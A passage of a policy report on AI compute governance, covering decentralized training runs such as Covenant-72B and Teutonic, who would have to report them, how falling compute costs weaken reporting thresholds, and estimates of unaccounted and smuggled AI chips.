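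Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table and by far the least training. Macrocosmos only wanted to show that the system worked, and it stopped the training after about two days because of the cost. At the run's speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, training on two trillion tokens would have taken seven years.

A model's size is a poor guide to the size of its training run. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a decentralized model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B, and calls it the largest on record. Even if it was the largest model, nobody can tell without a token count whether it was also the largest training run.

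### What became of the trillion-parameter run

In April 2026 the team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic and promised a much larger model. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," he wrote, as quoted in TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*. BlockEden.xyz gave the date as mid-to-late May.

There is no public sign that anyone had completed such a run by December 2026. That summer the subnet produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Its next project was a model with 110 billion parameters, but in August these were still random numbers and training had not begun, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. At Bittensor's conference in late September, the training result the organisers highlighted was another eight-billion-parameter run, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's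 *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

The May date was never realistic. Even Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The settings Lidin and colleagues report imply that Covenant-72B's training averaged about 7 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, a run the size of Kimi K2's would take about 17 months, and it would still be too small to trigger the European duty to notify or the laws of California, New York and South Korea.

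Participants in Teutonic-I competed to improve the current best version of the model instead of training it together. Whenever a challenger clearly beat that version, the challenger's model became the new starting point. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 attempts won. The developers report an MMLU score of 75.3 per cent, higher than that of Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. Nobody has independently reproduced this score, and the developers have not said whether test questions leaked into the training data.

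This method hardly needs fast network links, because participants exchange only finished models. It also makes the total compute very hard to count. Each participant chooses its own data, hardware and training time, so there may be no record of the total.

### Why Epoch AI expects no catch-up this decade

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close around mid-2031.

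Bandwidth would probably not prevent large training runs across many small clusters. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a run with about 64 times the compute of INTELLECT-1, and that overlapping communication with training would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

It would be harder to find enough chips. In principle there are plenty, since the largest data centres hold less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power and many chips elsewhere sit idle for long periods. But their owners would have to agree to take part. Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how many might:

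- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. An AI network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre that draws about a gigawatt and could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Today's decentralized networks would have to grow about 30-fold to match the first and 3,000-fold to match the second. Epoch AI concludes that their current growth could last another three to six years. Catching up would take five and a half years, so it would require a network roughly as large as Bitcoin's. Bitcoin grew that large because it pays its miners, and it is unclear who would pay as much for a decentralized AI model.

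Growth in the compute used for these runs already seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced as finished in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect reported on in December 2024. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. No larger public run appears to have followed. If frontier training compute grew fivefold again in 2026, the gap between the frontier and the largest of these runs is now closer to 5,000-fold. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though, and one rich sponsor could change it.

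The companies building these systems are more optimistic. Cruz argues that decentralized training could become cheaper than training in data centres because it can use older chips that nobody else wants. He says the 16 older A100 chips that held one copy of Orion-100B cost $20 an hour, compared with $50 an hour for a Covenant-72B node. If decentralized training does become cheaper, ordinary companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it.

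This comparison shows that joining costs less, but not that the computing is cheaper. Sixteen A100s have about the computing power of five H100s, and eight B200s have that of about 20. At Cruz's prices, each H100-equivalent therefore cost about $4 an hour for Orion-100B and about $2.50 for Covenant-72B. Any savings would have to come from the much cheaper interruptible chips that Macrocosmos plans to try next.

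### Whether compute thresholds still work

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centres that governments can easily find. Decentralized training would undermine that assumption if it reached the frontier. 0G Labs claims it has already proved with its model that frontier training doesn't need a billion-dollar data centre.

A legal threshold based on training compute doesn't depend on where the hardware sits, so a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 small nodes is as reportable as one in a single building. But a developer who doesn't report is harder to catch when the training is spread out. According to Epoch AI, decentralized projects limit which models regulators can control, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres.

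Decentralized training is still limited in scale. A network the size of Folding@home could pass the European threshold in about 50 days but would need well over a year to reach the American one. Europe's regulators therefore have more reason to plan for decentralized runs than California's do.

The loss of efficiency also helps regulators, because a developer that spreads training across many nodes would reach the reporting threshold with a weaker model than a company that trained in one place. If training on 10,000 nodes wastes five-sixths of the compute, a decentralized run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model about as good as a centralized run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The effect is much smaller with only eight nodes, where the same run would match a centralized one of about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

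On present evidence, decentralized training does not make compute thresholds ineffective. But it could undermine a duty to notify that began far below 10^25, because networks like Covenant AI's could reach that level without using any large cluster.

### Who reports a run without one owner

TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* describes the run as having "no single owner". If that were legally true, there might be nobody required to report it. The question did not arise in practice, because Covenant-72B used only about 1/20 of the compute that triggers the European duty to notify and about 1/200 of the compute that triggers the American laws. It would have arisen if Covenant AI had organised the same run with 10^26 FLOP.

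California's law covers a person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training. Covenant AI fits this description well because it designed the model and selected, prepared and hosted the training text that participants downloaded. It also changed the training settings when progress stalled late in the run, and then did the final fine-tuning itself. In *checkpoint one*, a mid-run update from Templar, the team writes that "we're training" the model.

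Covenant AI could object that the law also requires a developer to have used, or intended to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and that the chips belonged to other people. That argument looks weak, because a company that rents chips from Amazon also uses chips it doesn't own. Still, a cloud customer contracts for a definite amount of computing power, whereas Covenant AI relied on whoever joined.

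The European definition leads to much the same answer. A provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. Covenant AI published the weights under its own name for anyone to download. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, though sometimes the group as a whole may be.

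The participants are much less suitable than the organiser to carry a reporting duty. An average node supplied about 6 per cent of the computing power at any moment, so no single node would have passed 10^26 FLOP even in the larger run. Both American states could treat the participants as a "group of persons acting in concert", but that would give 70 or more anonymous strangers a duty that none of them could fulfil alone. Only the organiser could have counted the compute, assessed the risks or reported an incident.

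However, organisers can leave. When Covenant AI quit Bittensor, its founder Sam Dare accused Steeves of exerting control over a network that was supposed to have no one in charge, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. Other participants then restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from the published code without a central operator, BlockEden.xyz reports. If a large training run continued this way, an authority would have to decide whether the departed company was still responsible for it.

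The authority could also seek information from whoever runs the network. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* describes a fairly centralized system. Each subnet has an owner responsible for operating it, the Rao Foundation runs the computers that maintain the blockchain, and only a small group known as the Triumvirate can upgrade it. These people may not be developers under present law, but they are identifiable and could be made to answer questions. This arrangement may not last, because Steeves has published a plan to fully decentralize the network by about December 2027.

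Pluralis-8B had an organiser too, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. They describe an "Authorizer", a single program that decides which nodes may join, and services hosted by Pluralis that monitor the run and save copies of the model. Pluralis would therefore have trouble making the legal argument that it had only published software.

Teutonic-I is the hardest case. Dendrite Holdings published the model and might count as its provider in Europe, and named people organised the contest. But the organisers don't control how much compute each participant uses, so they might not know if the total passed a threshold. Each winner was a downstream modifier of the previous winner's model, and each could have used far less compute than the amount that gives a modifier its own duties. The law could require contest organisers to collect compute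 figures from participants, but the organisers would have few ways to check them.

Pluralis is also working on models whose complete weights no participant holds or can extract. An international body could download and test Covenant-72B, as it could any open-weight model. But it would need the network's cooperation to test one of these Pluralis models, and there might be no company able to provide a copy.

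### Public networks and hidden runs

Public networks have to advertise to attract strangers who will contribute chips and, if the network issues a currency, people who will buy it. Covenant AI released a copy of its model while training was still under way, Pluralis put up a public dashboard, and Lidin and colleagues counted participants from blockchain records. A monitoring body could follow such runs from the start with a few engineers, and might learn more than it would from the reports many companies file by law. Its only difficulty would be identifying who was responsible for the runs.

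A single operator who secretly controls every node poses the opposite problem. It would be clear who the developer was under the law, but nobody outside the organisation would know there was anything to report. Such an operator would not need to recruit strangers or guard against cheating participants, so the slow growth of volunteer networks is little reassurance. Rahman, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that decentralized training could allow a developer to get round rules that rely on finding large clusters. Most companies have no reason to try, because one large data centre is more efficient. A reporting duty is of little use against a developer willing to break the law without chip tracking or another independent means of detection.

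## What falling compute costs do to the number of unreported developers

The last two sections measured small developers by what training requires today. Those requirements are falling because chips are getting cheaper and training methods more efficient. In a few years, a developer now too small for any reporting duty may be able to train a model as capable as those that companies must report today, without spending more money.

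Let h be the factor by which the computation a dollar buys grows each year, and let a be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year as algorithms improve. Cheaper chips bring more developers up to the compute threshold at which they have to report, but better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model while staying below it.

### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates, puts h at 1.49, so a dollar buys about 50 per cent more computation each year. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars, then fitted a trend. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 1.36 to 1.66.

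Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Small developers may gain less than average from falling compute costs. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is probably less than an outsider would pay. Small developers also tend to rent chips, and rental prices depend on how scarce chips are as well as how good they are.

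### More efficient training

Estimates of a differ much more, partly because researchers have measured different things.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known relation between a model's prediction error L, its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

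L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers treated better methods as extra parameters and data that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, and fitted the growth rate to the results. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, so a is about 3. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months gives values of a from 5.3 to 1.8. This estimate leaves out everything developers do after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning.

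Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the methods stayed the same within each generation. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so

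a = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because *k* is uncertain. The estimate of *a* is 4 or 5 based on the first two Llama generations, but 20 based on Llama 3.1. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also excluded distilled models, which matters because distillation is one of the main ways for a small developer to catch up.

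MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an attempt to measure catching up directly. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. For each of a series of capability levels on a benchmark index, a MIRI researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line gives a = 16. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, gives a = 60.

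Most unreported developers repeat what a larger company has already shown to be possible, often using published methods and training on a stronger model's answers. The higher estimates therefore probably fit them better than 3 does, but 60 looks too high. Some newer models score well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, and the figure for a distilled model's training compute leaves out what was used to train the stronger model it learned from. MIRI's researcher himself expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

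*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of AI services at a given benchmark performance has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model, not of training it, and the drop partly reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of such price declines that attributes about 1.3-fold a year to hardware and, for open-weight models, about 3-fold to algorithms.

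The value of a may differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that small training runs gained much less from new methods than estimates for large runs would suggest. At around 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with the LSTM, an older network design. Those runs are at least ten billion times smaller than the ones that concern regulators, so a company just below a threshold may still get most of the benefit, though a hobbyist would get less.

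The same work attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This suggests efficiency improves in occasional jumps. Another jump could cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability faster than a legislature could change a reporting threshold.

### What a given capability will cost

If training a model with some capability takes C0 FLOP and K0 dollars today, then after t years it takes

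C(t) = C0 ÷ a^t

K(t) = K0 ÷ (a × h)^t

The table applies these formulas with h = 1.49.

| a | Estimate | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 | Cost after two years of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | $5.0 million |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | $1.3 million |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | $180,000 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | $12,500 |

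Uncertainty about chip prices has little effect on the cost. Across Epoch AI's interval for h, the cost in the first row ranges from $4 million to $6 million, while the choice of a changes the cost by a factor of 400. The last row is hard to believe because it implies that a hobbyist could afford a $100 million training run in two years. Even if a value of 60 is correct for the recent past, progress probably can't continue at that rate for long.

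Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, five times the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The compute needed to train an equally capable model by December 2026, 17 months later, depends on a, the factor by which that compute falls each year. If a is 3, the model would take about 10^26 FLOP, which is right at the threshold. If a is 6, it would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer would have to notify only the European authorities, and only if it placed the model on the European market. If a is 60, it would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under every threshold.

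### Falling behind while gaining dangerous capabilities

The largest companies are also spending more. Since 2020 the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year and its cost about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a fixed budget gets only 1.49 times as much compute each year, so every year it falls behind in raw compute by a factor of

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

But it can still gain dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer has $1.4 million to spend, which buys 10^24 FLOP at $2 an hour for an H100. Suppose also that the largest frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a model needs 2 × 10^25 to be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. If a is 3, the position changes like this:

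| | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the developer can afford | 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Compute the capability requires | 2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Largest frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Frontier run as a multiple of the developer's | 500 | 5,600 |

After two years the developer is 11 times further behind the frontier, but it can now train the dangerous model. Training it would use less than a quarter of the compute that triggers the European duty to notify.

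*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of falling compute costs. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the "performance effect", a given investment buys better performance over time, so the richest developers improve too. They will therefore usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, and other developers will reach it later.

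A model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better model exists elsewhere, though the better model may help with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use their models to find software flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

Several things could change how quickly capabilities spread. Leading companies may keep their best methods secret, which would lower *a* for everyone else. They may also publish a model's weights, which lets others skip the cost of training. If performance in some field reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and smaller developers can catch up.

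The two growth factors also give a rough estimate of how much warning governments would have. If frontier compute is G times a developer's own, and the developer's budget stays fixed, it will match today's frontier after

log G ÷ log (a × h) years

For the 500-fold gap in the example, the wait is about 4.2 years if a is 3, 2.8 years if it is 6, and 1.4 years if it is 60. The wait gets longer for later capabilities because the compute gap keeps growing. If a is 3, this developer needs about 1.8 years to repeat each year of frontier progress. The developers of the best open-weight models trail the leaders by months, presumably because they have far more compute than this developer and can learn from the leaders' models.

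### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. Each tenfold reduction in the compute threshold therefore takes in three to five times as many models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops tenfold in about two years, and several times as many developers could then afford that capability without spending more. This is only a rough guide to how quickly the number of capable developers might grow, because the paper counts models and some developers train more than one.

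Kumar and Manning assumed in their forecast that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from spending on the largest training run, which it assumes will use a $200 billion cluster by 2030, and then estimates how many other models will come close.

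| Threshold | Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | – |
| 10^26 | End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 10^26 | End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 10^26 | End of 2029 | – | 235 |

Epoch AI expects faster growth, but its median for the end of 2027 is just inside Kumar and Manning's interval. Its figure for the end of 2029 varies widely, from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms.

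These forecasts are hard to check against the number of models in 2026. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it believes passed 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out, but the list ends around the middle of 2025, so it gives only a minimum for today. Kumar and Manning forecast 32 to 64 such models by the end of 2025, which looked reasonable at that point. Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A newer count would involve more guesswork, because frontier companies now publish fewer details of their training.

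Both forecasts cover only well-known, announced models. They include models released only in China, which European and American law may not reach, and exclude any that developers keep secret. They are therefore a better guide to how regulators' workload could grow than to how much regulators would learn from a monitoring system.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because companies keep spending more on training. But the models just below it also become more capable, because each operation achieves more. If that gain is threefold each year, a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in December 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. Only the developer of the 2026 model would have to notify the European authorities before selling it in Europe.

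Regulators could also add to the number of unreported developers by raising the threshold as more models cross it. An office that has to follow 165 models instead of 33 may want to do this, and the EU can move its threshold in either direction. A higher threshold would reduce the workload by exempting smaller developers, just as their models were becoming more capable.

### Other ways to set a threshold

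To keep covering the same capabilities, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of *a* every year. The European threshold would drop from 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^24 in two years if *a* is 3, and to 2.8 × 10^23 if it is 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper written for MIRI, points out that the fall in required compute also moves dangerous training onto smaller clusters, which are harder to monitor. He argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

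On the slower estimates, that point is still years away. One H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that level in about eight years if a is 3 and five years if it is 6. Nobody knows whether efficiency can keep improving for that long.

Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into better algorithms. This would be drastic, and he acknowledges it would be hard to enforce. A reporting system doesn't need such restrictions, because it can remain useful while missing some developers. But the developers it misses will be more capable each year that its threshold stays the same.

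A relative threshold would rise with the compute used in the largest training run so far. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly stable. They suggest that a regulator could fix the reference figure for three months at a time, so developers would know in advance whether they were covered.

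A relative threshold rises fivefold a year if frontier compute does. If the largest run today is 5 × 10^26, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 now and 1.25 × 10^27 in two years. A developer could then train a model with more compute than Grok 4 used, and with better methods, without having to report it. A relative threshold is a good way to choose which leading companies to watch closely, but it would exempt the developers that this report is about.

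A capability-based threshold would apply to any model that could do some specified thing, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. It would cover distilled and modified models, however little compute they took, and gains in algorithmic efficiency would not weaken it.

Its main weakness is that nobody can measure a capability before training the model, and capabilities can appear abruptly as performance improves, as Pilz and colleagues note. Another is that, as Barnett writes, benchmarks often miss important capabilities and their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A small developer that never tests its model may not know that it has a duty to report, and one that suspects it does has a reason not to test.

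| Threshold | When a developer knows it applies | Number of models covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Before training | Rises every year | Capable models that take less compute |
| Relative compute | Before training, once the regulator sets the reference | Roughly steady | Everyone well behind the frontier |
| Capability | After training and testing | Rises as capabilities spread | Models that nobody tests |

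A threshold in dollars, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would weaken faster than one in FLOP because chips also get cheaper. The bill's $100 million now buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chip rents fell as fast as chip prices, it would buy 10^26 FLOP about ten months from now.

The best compromise is probably to use compute and capability together. A low compute threshold could trigger a short notice and a standard set of tests, and only developers whose models did well on dangerous tasks would have heavier duties. This would make the list of developers much longer. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, fewer than half of which met its criteria for a notable model. A regulator could handle several hundred short notices, but it would have to keep lowering the threshold, and it would still depend on developers to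 come forward.

### Compute used after training

All these thresholds except the capability-based one rely on training compute, which has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models often do better when they use more compute to work on a problem before answering. The laws described earlier don't count this compute towards their thresholds.

A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Better training methods may account for some of the difference, but a reporting threshold set between their compute levels would still have covered only GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

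Developers can also trade off training compute against the compute used to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold at the same performance. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer could cut training compute at least tenfold and make up for it by using ten times as much compute per answer. A model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train might then take 2 × 10^25 or less, well below California's threshold.

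This would be a poor bargain for a company with millions of customers, which would pay the extra cost on every answer, but it would suit someone who needs a model only for a few attacks. The extra cost will also fall quickly if the price of running models keeps dropping 5- to 10-fold a year.

Barnett raises a possible limit. If reaching a dangerous level takes a lot of computation per task, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and a government could already be monitoring those. A reporting duty on data centre operators would then help, but operators might struggle to recognise the danger, because a model reasoning about an attack uses chips in much the same way as one answering ordinary customers.

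## Estimating how much computing power reports miss

A monitoring body can estimate how much computing power its reports leave out without hearing from a single developer. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, so outsiders can work out roughly how many exist. The body then subtracts the chips it can already place:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips with a known location and owner

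largest hidden run = unaccounted chips × operations per second × seconds

### If one per cent is missing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Take 15.7 million as the figure for December 2025, and suppose that a monitoring body cannot account for 1 per cent of it, or 157,000. If one developer ran all of those for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it would perform

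157,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is over five times California's threshold and slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, or 0.18 per cent of the stock. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900.

The calculation assumes that one developer owns all the missing chips and keeps them in one place. If the chips are spread across many small clusters, the developer loses efficiency, and if they belong to hundreds of unconnected owners, the largest run is far smaller. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that large AI companies now widely train in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. At that speed, the same chips could perform up to 1.1 × 10^27 operations.

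According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would have grown since December 2025 to about 41 million H100-equivalents, and a missing 1 per cent could support a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 0.07 per cent of the world's chips. A body that accounted for the same share of chips every year would therefore miss larger runs as the stock grew.

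### How exact the total is

Epoch AI builds its total from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. A range that wide for the whole stock would run from 10 to 24 million. The true error is probably smaller, since mistakes about different chips partly cancel out, but even a 10 per cent error in the total would be ten times the missing 1 per cent.

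Two of Epoch AI's publications differ by more than that. In April 2026, Epoch described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million instead of 15.7 million.

Epoch AI's count covers only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it excludes the consumer graphics cards that trained most of Pluralis-8B. It also includes chips that owners have retired and delivered chips that may not yet have a building to house them.

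The second half of the subtraction is no easier, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the stock. Subtracting their share leaves about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, most of which belong to well-known companies. A monitoring body that knows Microsoft owns a chip can ask Microsoft who is using it.

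Estimates like these can therefore show that a gap of several million chips is unlikely, but they cannot detect a gap of 157,000. The body would need the chipmakers' own records to do that. Chips are at least easier to count than most things governments try to control, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number.

### The CFC-11 precedent

Atmospheric scientists have detected unreported production by comparing reports with an independent total. One example is CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that was used in making insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments report how much CFC-11 their factories make, and by 2010 they reported almost none.

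Air-sampling stations measure how much CFC-11 the atmosphere contains, and chemists know how quickly it breaks down. They can therefore calculate emissions without asking anyone:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual CFC-11 emissions after 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, higher than in the previous decade. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so the scientists expected some emissions, but not a rise. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. A year later Matt Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

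The reports had looked complete, and the problem showed up only in the independent total, which is a good argument for keeping such a total for AI chips. But the scientists were looking for a 25 per cent increase in a quantity they could measure well. Wind also carried everyone's emissions to their stations, whereas chips send out no such signal. And the finding was published about six years after the increase began, while a training run can be over in three months.

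### Chips diverted to China

The best-studied missing chips are those smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the total computing power that Epoch AI believes China has.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips twice, working from opposite ends of the trade. It first listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diversion is discovered. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

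The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brought the estimate to 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines both methods, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

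Two earlier estimates overlap with it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk made the second by extending their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
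| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's vendor method also follows CNAS. The discovery rate matters most and is hardest to check. Epoch AI allows a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and the same list of cases implies eight times as many chips at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

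Trade records alone reveal very little diversion. C4ADS used them to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, nearly 200 times as much. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

If one developer held all 660,000 chips, it could perform 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, though nobody has suggested that one does. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a buyer with 300 H100s would need over two and a half years to reach even the European threshold. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If the chips in either case went to a few large buyers, those buyers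 could train models at the scale the laws are meant to cover.

### What Megaspeed's records can and cannot establish

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, shows how hard it is to estimate the number of missing chips from sales records.

According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, those imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most appear to be newer models. That would be enough for 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had noticed a similar mismatch between the company's imports and its disclosed data centre capacity.

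However, chips can be missing from a data centre for innocent reasons, such as being in transit, in storage or at a site the inspectors did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

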